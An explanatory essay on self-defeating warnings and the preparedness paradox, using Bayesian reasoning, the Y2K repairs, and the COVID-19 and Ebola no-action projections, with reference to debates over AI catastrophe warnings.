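# Self-defeating AI warnings and how to score forecasts that provoked a response

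## What is a self-defeating warning?

A self-defeating warning makes the harm it predicts less likely because people act on it. For example, when doctors warn of an epidemic, people may stay at home and slow its spread. If the harm then doesn't occur, the warning looks the same as a false alarm. Sociologists, epidemiologists and professional forecasters have all had to try to tell the two apart. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem, because many of those who warn of AI disasters are also working to prevent them.

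In November 2026, weather authorities warned Portugal of dangerous winds and heavy rain from Storm Charles, and the country closed its schools and non-essential public services. The storm then did less damage than many people had feared. *The Preparedness Paradox* (Pande, 2026) describes how people joked on social media that the storm had fallen short of the warnings, and how opposition politicians accused the government of an expensive overreaction.

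The sequence has three steps: a warning, a response and an outcome. The response is whatever people did because of the warning, here the closures and the hurried arrangements that families made. The sociologist Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* that forecasting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet. Similarly, the warning could not have slowed the wind, but a warning can change how many people are under the trees when they fall.

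In a self-fulfilling prophecy, someone believes a thing, acts on the belief, and thereby makes it true (Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). A self-defeating warning differs in the last step, because the action makes the belief false. Biggs's test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. For Portugal, that means asking what would have happened if people had ignored the warning and gone to work. This is the counterfactual, the outcome under a different response, and nobody ever observes it directly. The harm averted is the harm expected without the response minus the harm that occurred with it. If forecasters expected forty injuries without closures and hospitals treated ten, the harm averted is thirty injuries, although only the ten were observed.

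By this definition, a warning can be self-defeating and still come partly true, because a response that halves the deaths does not prevent the rest. But if the storm was always going to miss, the warning was not self-defeating. The closures prevented nothing, even if everyone obeyed them. Anyone who calls a warning "self-defeating" after a quiet outcome is therefore claiming that the threat was real and that the response reduced it, and needs evidence for both.

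### Predictions, projections and modest probabilities

Whether a quiet outcome counts against a forecaster depends first on what the forecaster claimed. "Ten people will die on Thursday" is a prediction, a statement of what will happen after everything has had its effect, including people's responses to the prediction. "Forty people will die if everyone travels as usual" is a no-action projection, an estimate of what will happen if nobody responds, and it doesn't claim that nobody will. Suppose people don't travel as usual and three die. The prediction was wrong, but we can't tell from the three deaths whether the projection was wrong too.

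A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome given that a stated condition holds, such as "if the schools close, there is a 5% chance that a child dies in the storm". A no-action projection is similar, with inaction as its condition. The outcome tests either claim directly only if its condition is met.

Plain prediction is the hardest of these to do well when people will hear the forecast, because the forecaster has to foresee their reaction. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) study the harms that forecasting can do. Among other questions, they ask how far forecasters can foresee such reactions, and how the likely harm differs between publishing a forecast and keeping it private. In some situations, people's reactions would make any number the forecaster published wrong.

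Other warnings are about disasters that probably will not happen. In a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, described by its author in Time in 2023, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction, if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. (This is also a conditional forecast.) Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% gives a 90% chance of no disaster, while a skeptic who puts it at 1% gives a 99% chance. If no disaster happens, the evidence therefore favors the skeptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

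This difference is easy to miss when old warnings are compared with new ones. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares current talk of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade with earlier alarms, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a third world war. Mueller has a fair point about the record of confident predictions of doom. But while the absence of that war is strong evidence against Morgenthau's claim, it would be very weak evidence against a forecast that gave the war a 10% chance.

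### The preparedness paradox and Rose's prevention paradox

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that preparation was unnecessary because the outcome was harmless, when the preparation prevented the harm. If a storm would have hurt nobody anyway, a Portuguese politician who called the closures needless would not be making this mistake, because the closures really were unnecessary.

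In the spring of 2020, skeptics cited the low death rates among COVID-19 patients in South Korea and Singapore as a sign that the world was panicking over nothing. The philosopher Boudry replied in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it* that both countries had kept the rate low by acting fast, and that a critic of a lockdown should look at the deaths expected without it, not the deaths that occurred. He also granted that the forecasts might have been wrong because of a bad assumption or a modelling error. His examples are imperfect because both countries tested very widely, and wide testing finds mild cases, which lowers the measured death rate whether or not the response saves anyone.

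*The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes the same problem as a matter of degree, in which the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. In the post's example, a critic had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an exaggeration because the predicted disaster never came. According to the post, one reason it never came is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

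Many writers call this mistake the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had already used that name in 1981 for a different paradox, in which a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Seat belts are one of his examples. They save many lives across a country, yet nearly everyone who buckles up on a given morning would have arrived safely without a belt. Rose's paradox holds even when people know exactly how many lives a measure saves, whereas the preparedness paradox arises because people get the cause of a good outcome wrong.

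The confusion persists in scientific journals. *Mechanics of pandemics*, a review by Contreras, Dönges and colleagues published in August 2026, uses "prevention paradox" for what is in fact the preparedness paradox, the tendency to take the absence of severe illness among one's friends as a sign of overreaction. The review explains well why this happens. If a disease puts many of its victims in hospital, authorities must keep infections very low to protect the hospitals, and at that level most people know nobody who is ill. Rose's meaning is also still in use, for instance in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*. People probably mix up the two problems because each can weaken public support for prevention.

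Self-defeating warnings are much older than the names for them. In the Book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. Merton discussed predictions of this sort in a 1936 essay, and in a 1948 footnote he called them "suicidal" prophecies, the counterpart of self-fulfilling ones. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to make it true, as when a rumor of insolvency starts a run that ruins a sound bank. That term passed into everyday English, but its opposite attracted little attention, as Biggs remarked in 2011. Later writers used milder names for the opposite. Econlib, an online economics library, calls Merton's 1936 idea the "self-defeating prediction", and Boudry wrote of a "self-defeating prophecy". The term "preparedness paradox" has a separate origin. General Omar Bradley used it at a congressional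 hearing in 1949 for a different dilemma, that a country needs an army ready to fight but could bankrupt itself paying for one. The term became common in its present sense during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Rival explanations of a harmless outcome

When a warning goes out, people respond and nothing terrible happens, there are at least five possible reasons.

- The threat was unreal. The forecasters misread the storm, or their model was wrong.
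- The response worked. The storm was as bad as they said, and people were out of its way.
- Something else removed the threat. The storm turned out to sea.
- Luck. The roof of the bus station came down at four in the morning.
- The harm is late, or nobody has noticed it yet. The flood cracked a foundation that will fail next winter.

More than one of these can be true at once. A storm can be weaker than forecast and still dangerous enough for the closures to have saved someone. It can also be hard to classify a case. Econlib credits the twentieth century's warnings of mass starvation with helping to spur the farming breakthroughs that made famine unlikely. If that is right, the response worked. But if plant breeders would have made the same discoveries anyway, something else removed the threat, and the warnings were not self-defeating.

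These arguments usually give too little weight to luck. When an animal disease jumps to a human, it usually doesn't lead to lasting spread, and Contreras and colleagues note that chance alone can end an outbreak that could have become a pandemic. An official who quarantined the first few patients may have stopped a catastrophe, or the disease may not have spread any further even without the quarantine.

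Lateness matters for current AI warnings. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and that they expected it within 6 to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same failed script for thirty years. That record is a reason to doubt the warning, but defenders were also at work during those years, so any of the five explanations could account for it. The absence of a catastrophe in the first two months after the Axios report is only weak evidence against the warning, because most of the forecast period remained.

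### What a quiet outcome proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a quiet outcome should change anyone's mind. Suppose a threat is 60% likely to be real. If it is real, it causes disaster with probability 90% when nobody responds and 20% when people do. If it is unreal, it never causes disaster. The rule is then:

P(real | quiet) = P(quiet | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(quiet | real) × P(real) + P(quiet | unreal) × P(unreal)]

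Here P(real | quiet) is the probability that the threat was real, given that nothing happened. Without a response, a real threat passes quietly 10% of the time, so this probability is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. With a response, a real threat passes quietly 80% of the time, so it rises to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.40), or about 55%. It may be easier to picture 1,000 separate warnings of this kind, of which 600 concern real threats.

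| | Disasters | Quiet, threat real | Quiet, threat unreal | Belief in the threat after quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 540 | 60 | 400 | 60 of 460, or 13% |
| People respond | 120 | 480 | 400 | 480 of 880, or 55% |

If the predicted harm doesn't occur, that is strong evidence of a false alarm when nobody responded to the warning, but after a strong response it lowers belief in the threat only from 60% to 55%. The preparedness paradox is the mistake of judging a warning by the first row of the table when the second applies.

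A quiet outcome still helps the skeptics a little, but it doesn't vindicate either side. If the response never caused a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, then 60 of the 480 real threats in the second row would have passed quietly anyway, through luck or some other cause, and the response averted disaster in the other 420. "It was prevented" is therefore the right explanation for 48% of all 880 quiet outcomes. "It was never going to happen" is right for at least 45%, or 52% if the lucky escapes are included.

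A quiet outcome after a response also doesn't bring believers and skeptics closer together. A believer who starts out 90% sure that the threat is real ends up 88% sure, and a skeptic who starts at 10% ends at 8%. If nobody had responded, the same outcome would have lowered the believer to 47% and the skeptic to 1%. In this example, only a disaster would settle the matter, because disasters happen only if the threat is real, and the response has made a disaster unlikely.

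The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the decision to respond reveals nothing about the threat. If officials close schools only when they have unusually good evidence of danger, the closure is itself a reason to start above 60%. The second, which matters more, is how well the response works. If it cuts the chance of disaster only from 90% to 80%, a quiet outcome lowers belief in the threat to 23%, which supports the skeptics. Much of the argument after a quiet outcome is about how effective the response was, and both sides can abuse this estimate, since a forecaster whose warning failed can always claim the response was superb and a critic can always call it useless. The estimate has to come from evidence other than the quiet outcome, such as wind gauges, damage surveys, or a neighboring district that kept its schools open. For the Y2K bug, a fault in the way computers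 stored dates, it has to come from the machines that nobody repaired.

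## Did the Y2K repairs prevent a disaster?

The Y2K ("year 2000") bug arose because programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by writing years with two digits, so that 1950 became 50 and 1999 became 99. Programmers kept doing this after memory became cheaper. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1950 by taking 50 from 99, which gives 49. A year later the same program would take 50 from 00 and get −50. It might then carry on, pass the wrong number to other systems, or stop. The historian Loeb explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that it was very hard to predict which of these a particular system would do.

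Some personal computers would also reset their clocks to 1980, and some programs had no 29 February in 2000. People worried most about embedded chips, the small processors inside pumps, lifts and power stations, because often nobody knew which of them kept track of the date. The repairs were usually simple. A programmer could expand each year to four digits, or add a rule that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019. But someone had to find the dates first, sometimes in millions of lines of code, and check afterwards that the repair had broken nothing else. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a study for the US Commerce Department, found that this searching and testing made up most of the cost.

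The totals are rough because nobody kept a common set of accounts. Most of the figures below come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The figure for private spending comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
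|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.3 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, consultants | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organizations worldwide | $200 billion |
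| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

These totals also include some new equipment that firms would have bought sooner or later anyway.

### The places that did little

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist Quiggin argued that most of the money was wasted. He wasn't relying on hindsight, since he had written in newspaper articles in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He accepted that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and that a few critical systems needed serious work. For everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing something only after it breaks.

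His main evidence comes from places that prepared little but had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe almost ignored it. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. But as midnight approached New York, computers across Europe were clearly still working. Small firms and schools that had not prepared reopened in January with few or no problems.

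Forecasters had expected worse. In early 1999 the Senate committee published Gartner's predictions in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Gartner expected 15% of companies and government agencies in the best-prepared countries to have at least one critical failure, compared with 33% in a group that included Italy and 66% in a group that included Russia. Nobody counted failures in a way that could test these percentages, but the committee later admitted that it was surprised by how little disruption there was abroad.

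Gartner's figures were predictions, because they already allowed for the repairs that Gartner expected each country to make. To defend them, Gartner's supporters have to show that Italy made more repairs than Gartner expected, not just that it made some. In January 2000, John Koskinen, who coordinated the American response, said that the world as we knew it would have ended if repair work had stopped two years earlier. His claim was instead a no-action projection, and a quiet New Year after a huge repair effort does little to test it.

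### Were Italy and Russia valid comparison groups?

A comparison group must face the same threat but respond less or not at all. Italy faced much the same threat as other rich countries, but it did more in response than it appeared to. International Data Corporation estimated that Italians spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone. There was no good count of digital systems, so the International Y2K Cooperation Center used the number of telephone lines instead. Italy spent $97 per line in 1999, about half the United States' $195.

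Some of the Italian work was also unknown to the Italian government. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) draws on a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers. It reports that when Italy's coordinator finally asked the key utilities about their repairs, they told him the work was done. Multinational companies that depended on those utilities had probably been helping them for some time, and nobody had told the government.

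Starting late also saved money. In 1996 it cost an estimated $1 to $2 to repair a line of business code. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, automated tools eventually cut this to a few pennies. This helps explain why Italy spent so much less than the $34 billion that the computer scientist Howard Rubin had estimated its software repairs would cost. But the gap is large, and Rubin's estimate may have been far too high, which would support Quiggin. Either way, Italy did respond, though late and fairly cheaply, so its experience can't show what would have happened without a response.

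Russia is a worse comparison, because it depended less on computers and could more easily do without them. Umpleby reports that the automatic controls in Russian and Ukrainian fossil-fuel power plants had Y2K faults, and that staff ran the plants by hand. American and European organizations also helped local engineers repair essential equipment. An American utility with fewer people trained to run its plant by hand might not have managed as well.

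Quiggin responded to both objections. He accepted that very poor countries had few computers that could fail, but called this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were widely used. He argued that countries with older machines should, if anything, have had more trouble. He also thought that borrowing other countries' work made little sense if each device really needed its own inspection, and that if borrowing did work, Australia should have done it too.

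He is right about Italy's dependence on computers, but his point about borrowing is true of only some systems. When a manufacturer repairs a standard product, every customer can use the repair, and an article in The Conversation argues that such patches protected people who had not prepared. But a manufacturer's patch can't repair a payroll program that a bank wrote for itself in 1975. If Italian banks left many such programs alone and the programs still ran well, that would be strong evidence for Quiggin, but nobody seems to have found out whether this happened.

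Australia could perhaps have saved money by waiting, but if every country had waited, nobody would have built the tools or found out which equipment was safe. This is an example of spillover, in which people who respond to a warning also protect those who don't. Spillover makes the unprepared look safer than they would have been if nobody had prepared.

Small firms offer a better comparison, because some ran a product with the repair and others ran the same product without it. The Senate committee collected reports that some merchants who hadn't installed a free upgrade to their payment software had charged customers more than once. A small trucking firm in Portland hadn't upgraded its accounting package and couldn't open its accounts. In France, more than 15% of small businesses reportedly had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems. The committee didn't verify these reports,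 but they suggest that the upgrades worked and usually prevented only a nuisance.

### The quiet rollovers of 1999

Quiggin's other main argument is that the bug had already had a chance to cause failures before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new dates months early. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs.

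Zero critical failures was a reasonable best guess, but the true number could have been higher. If critical failures happen independently and three were expected in 1999, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, so seeing none that year was just about compatible with five or six in 2000. The systems that met the date early were also a poor test of the worst fears. Brown and Campbell noted that early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, whereas most of the faulty embedded chips would fail at midnight on 31 December. Most large companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, which may partly explain the lack of critical failures in 1999. The 1999 rollovers are therefore good evidence about accounting software in unprepared firms but weak evidence about power stations.

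The failures that did happen that year are better evidence for "fix on failure". Surveys before New Year found that more than 70% of American companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard about almost none of them. This is evidence that the bug was widespread and that staff could usually deal with it. Brown and Campbell cite a survey that found about 10% of businesses were already using "fix on failure" for equipment with embedded chips.

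### Does a fault found in testing show that a disaster was coming?

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Thomas (2017) argued that the threat was real and that the repairs were a major success. He had led Deloitte's international Y2K work and audited the Y2K program at Britain's air traffic control service, so he knew the systems well but had a professional stake in the answer.

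Much of his evidence comes from tests. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler closed its Sterling Heights plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. When the date changed, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll failed. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test on a reactor in 1998. The computers couldn't recognize the date and shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 of them used dates. Three of those 83, or about 4%, had a Y2K fault.

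These tests prove that the fault was real. But to cause a disaster, a fault must also stop something important, last longer than people can manage without the machine, and perhaps occur in many places at once. A car plant can prop open its gates and record its workers' hours on paper. Shutting down a reactor is usually safe, but it would be dangerous if many shut down on the same January night, because a reactor still needs electricity to cool its core after it stops. Kraft's three controllers were a serious problem for the company, which would have had to stop a production line to avoid selling undercooked food, but few other people would have been seriously affected.

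Thomas's tests are also the memorable ones, and for most of them we don't know how many similar machines passed. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The International Y2K Cooperation Center added that when equipment with these chips did "fail", it often lost some management information while the service continued. It thought the danger was greater in financial and business systems, many of which would have stopped completely without repairs.

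This counts against the most frightening predictions, which depended on the chips. At least some of the testing was useful, because it showed that nearly all the chips were safe. But anyone still checking office equipment chip by chip in late 1999 was probably wasting money.

An accident at an aluminum plant gives better evidence of danger than any of the tests. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, a control program calculated a value of zero where it could accept only a positive number. The whole system shut down at once, damaging equipment and delaying production. A second plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard about the accident, switched to manual control and avoided the damage. The threat, the warning and the comparison between the two plants are all unusually clear. The fault concerned leap years rather than two-digit dates, but the case shows that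 a small date error could do expensive physical damage and that a warning could prevent it.

### What still went wrong

Thomas also lists more than thirty kinds of failure that happened after midnight. Many were comic, such as a $91,250 bill for a video that was apparently a hundred years overdue. A few sound alarming, including 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate committee's list mentions no shutdowns at American, Spanish or Japanese plants. It has minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven American plants, problems with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones, and a few faults at Japanese ones, including a substation failure. In Umpleby's breakdown by severity, 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% briefly interrupted a service and 4% interrupted one significantly. Some power equipment did fail, but demand was low over the holiday, so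 other plants had capacity to spare and customers didn't lose their supply.

The most troubling case was in Britain, where a laboratory computer system used by nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk learned too late that they should have had further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition. "Fix on failure" depends on someone noticing the failure, which is much harder when a computer produces a believable wrong number than when a gate won't open.

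The repairs themselves caused some harm. A faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and unable to process most of it for several days. In Milwaukee, software that the telephone company had updated for Y2K filled the government pages of the directory with errors. An estimate of how much harm the repairs prevented has to subtract such damage.

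### Three separate claims

People who argue about Y2K often confuse three claims: that the fault was real, that the repairs prevented serious harm, and that the spending was worth it.

**The fault was real.** The tests and the failures settle this, and Quiggin doesn't deny it. Anyone who calls Y2K a hoax is wrong.

**The repairs very likely prevented serious harm at large organizations whose critical systems relied on dates.** Quiggin, the leading skeptic, comes close to agreeing in the comments on *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event. Replying to programmers, he accepts that for such organizations Y2K "was a big deal" and the repairs were a success. But the evidence falls well short of showing that the repairs saved civilization. The chips were mostly safe, and Thomas himself says that systems were less interdependent than people had feared and that the threat had been exaggerated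 to some extent.

**The spending was worth it.** This is the hardest claim to judge, because the program could have been worth its cost overall even if much of the spending was wasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans spent $20 billion on critical systems and prevented $200 billion of damage, and spent another $80 billion on everything else and prevented $10 billion. The whole program would have prevented $210 billion of damage for $100 billion, but the work on less critical systems would have cost eight times what it saved. Thomas would be right to call the program a success, even though Quiggin would also be right to call most of the spending a waste.

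Something like this probably happened, though nobody knows the proportions. Quiggin sat on the board of a government organization that mainly produced reports, and he recalls official advice to check even the microwave ovens for compliance. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but it relied on what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, when the projected failure rate for chips was still 2–3%. Spending that was sensible on that evidence could still have been unnecessary. Quiggin thinks the evidence had turned decisively against the need for it by the middle of 1999, when much of the money had already been spent.

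### What nobody measured

Governments could have learned much more than they did. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits. The final report of the US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion was about 30 pages long and mostly described the council's own activities. Quiggin later wrote that almost no peer-reviewed research had evaluated how serious the problem was or which response would have been best.

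The failures were badly recorded too. Companies and countries had no reason to publicize them. Senator Bob Bennett, the committee's chairman, said in the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about theirs. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. The United States had no regular way of asking its more than 23 million small businesses what had happened.

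The most useful missing record is a list of unrepaired systems, chosen without regard to how they fared, that shows what each did in January 2000. Firms could also have kept unrepaired copies of their software and run them on spare machines with the clock set forward. That would have shown fairly directly which repairs mattered, and cost very little compared with the repairs. Without such records, both sides have to argue from anecdotes and from comparisons between countries that differed in too many ways.

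### "Another Y2K"

Y2K has since become a standard example of a false alarm. Thomas complained in 2017 that people used it to argue for ignoring expert warnings about climate change. In 2026, several commentators applied the example to AI. The computer scientist Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, called the claim that AI might soon kill everyone vague and unfalsifiable, and brought up the Year 2000 bug. Others made the comparison in their titles, such as *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) and *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026).

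Y2K is a poor example of experts panicking about nothing, because the fault was real and the repairs very likely prevented some serious failures. The comparison in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) is easier to defend. Willies, who writes from the left, accepts that the bug was real but says that fear created a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now making money from anxiety about AI in the same way. This resembles Quiggin's view of the costs. The argument could be true of AI even if some of the dangers are real, just as consultants sold needless upgrades in 1999 while other people fixed genuine faults.

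Loeb regards Y2K as a challenge that people successfully met, and says that we cannot learn from it whether AI will end the world. He draws a different lesson, from how the problem arose. Around 1970, official American standards allowed two-digit years because they were efficient and saved money. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" in 1971, but few people paid much attention until the 1990s, when electricity, banking and telephones already depended on computers. Loeb suggests looking for similar choices now, as companies build AI into finance, telecommunications, and oil and gas. This use of the analogy is more modest and better supported, because it depends only on the history of the fault, not on what the repairs prevented.

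The analogy between Y2K and AI fails in several ways, some of which Bryan (2026) points out in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*. Y2K had a deadline, so predictions of chaos on 1 January 2000 could be checked the next day, while the disaster in an undated AI warning can stay "five years away" indefinitely. The deadline also kept managers from putting off repairs. And nobody wanted the Y2K bug, whereas many people want more powerful AI and are paying to build it.

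Engineers also knew what the Y2K fault was and how to repair it. Nobody can point to a line of code that will cause an AI catastrophe, which leaves more room to doubt that one is coming. But if the danger is real, the lack of a known repair makes it harder to prevent. Chrysler could set its clocks forward, watch the plant fail, repair it and run the test again. AI developers can test a model before they release it, but they have no comparable way to see how millions of people will use it or what its more capable successors will do.

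## Why are projections of inaction remembered as failed predictions?

Few of the people who warned about Y2K wrote down exactly what they expected if nobody repaired anything. Epidemic modelers usually publish a no-action projection beside the results of several possible responses, and they state the condition attached to each. Two of these no-action projections became famous, one of 2.2 million American deaths from COVID-19 and the other of 1.4 million Ebola cases in West Africa. Neither came true, and many people remember both as failed predictions, although in each case the modelers wrote at the time that the number was unlikely to come true.

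### 510,000 deaths in Great Britain

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020, *Report 9*). The simulated people lived in households, went to school or work, and infected each other. The team assumed that each case would at first infect 2.4 other people, and that 0.9% of infected people in Great Britain would die. They then varied what people and governments did.

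| Response | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine, and the over-70s cut their contacts | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: everyone cuts their contacts, with other measures, on and off for two years | 8,700–98,000 | no figure given |

The top row applied only in the "absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. That condition didn't hold, since the British government ordered a lockdown a week later. After two years the UK had recorded roughly 190,000 deaths with COVID-19 on the death certificate, and the United States had recorded nearly a million. By then vaccines and more contagious variants had also changed the epidemic, so none of the three rows describes what happened.

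Within days, people were repeating the top figure without its condition. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths might now stay below 20,000, and several American commentators reported this as a drastic retreat from his forecast of 500,000. He hadn't changed his mind about how deadly the virus was, but Britain had moved from the top row of the table to the bottom one, where 20,000 is well within the range. The 20,000 figure was the better one to criticize, because it was a prediction for the policy Britain had adopted. Deaths passed 20,000 before the end of April.

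The report's projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would change their behavior, which is a much stronger condition than the government doing nothing. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behavior without orders, so the report can also be fairly criticized for giving no figure for that case. Subtracting the actual deaths from 510,000 credits the lockdowns with protecting people who would have stayed at home anyway. An estimate of the lives that lockdowns saved needs a baseline that includes voluntary changes in behavior.

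The omission also weakened the policy advice. The modelers rejected mitigation because it would still leave hospitals needing at least eight times as many intensive care beds as they had. If frightened people had cut their contacts further than the rules required, the shortage would have been smaller, though perhaps still disastrous.

The single figure of 510,000 also looked more precise than it was. The team put the fatality rate between 0.4% and 1.4%, which by simple scaling gives about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. This range excludes additional deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals, which the modelers left out.

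### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 2,914 cases of Ebola, and the total was doubling about every 20 days. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), extended this growth to 20 January 2015 and projected 550,000 cases. The paper also estimated that officials missed three cases for every two they reported, which raised the total to 1.4 million. Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behavior, such as safer burials.

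The same paper contains far more hopeful scenarios. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated elsewhere by late December, the epidemic would almost be over by 20 January. The modelers also estimated the effect of delay. If hospitals began to take in a growing share of patients on 23 September, new cases would peak at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later would raise the peak to 4,178, and starting two months later would lead to 10,184 new cases a day by 20 January.

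The United States and international organizations had already promised help when the paper came out. Meltzer and colleagues wrote that as the help arrived, the higher projections would become "very unlikely". The CDC also said in its announcement, as printed in the trade magazine Infection Control Today, that the figures were based on August data and did not reflect current conditions.

By 18 January the two countries had reported about 18,800 cases. If officials were still missing three cases for every two they found, the true number was about 47,000. The projection of 1.4 million also included unreported cases, so the larger number is the right comparison, and the projection was still about thirty times too high.

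Some journalists left out the condition behind the figure. Sheridan (2014), in *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, opened by calling it a "worst-case scenario", which suggests very bad luck, when the figure depended on whether anyone sent more help. On the same day, Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic* explained that cases could reach 1.4 million if current efforts didn't increase at all. The CDC bears some responsibility for how people remember the number. It called its estimates "a warning and a call to action", as Medical News Today reported, and used the highest one to win support, so it should have expected the public to forget the others. In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier estimates had shown what could happen "if nothing were done". Even this was imprecise, because the original calculation had about 10% of patients already in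 treatment units.

The unmet condition doesn't explain all of the error. Meltzer and colleagues expected 8,000 reported cases by 30 September, but the World Health Organization had counted only about 6,000 by 28 September, before most of the new foreign treatment units opened. Even in the scenario where the response started earliest, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day, whereas reported cases never reached 200 a day. The actual response differed from the one in that scenario, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model was too pessimistic even about what would happen with a response.

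The modelers also projected too far ahead. They wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, yet their famous figure was for a date nearly five months after their data ended. Small errors compound over that time. If 8,000 cases at the end of September double every 20 days, they reach about 390,000 by 20 January, but if they double every 30 days, they reach about 110,000. The model also held behavior constant, although another team modeling Liberia that autumn allowed burial practices and hospital use to change over time.

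This also casts doubt on how far the warning was self-defeating. Much of the response was to Ebola itself rather than to the projection. Families who stopped washing the bodies of the dead were often reacting to the deaths around them, and the US government had promised help before the CDC published its figures.

### Model error and scenario error

A projection can miss for two reasons. Scenario error comes from wrong assumptions about the inputs, such as how many people will stay at home. Model error is what remains when the inputs are right. To separate them, someone has to keep the original model, replace the assumed inputs with the ones that occurred, and run it again. Then:

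observed − projected = (observed − rerun) + (rerun − projected)

The first bracket is the model error and the second is the scenario error. Suppose modelers project 500 deaths without a response, but people respond and 60 die. Rerunning the model with the actual response gives 30 deaths. The projection was 440 too high because the scenario error added 470 and the model error subtracted 30. The model underestimated deaths, so a critic who called the modelers alarmist would be wrong about the direction of its error.

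Something similar may be true of *Report 9*. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing the report's tables. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reran the model later in 2020 and found that it would have forecast Britain's first wave well if it had assumed that each case initially infected about 3.5 people instead of 2.4. This suggests the original team underestimated how fast the virus spread.

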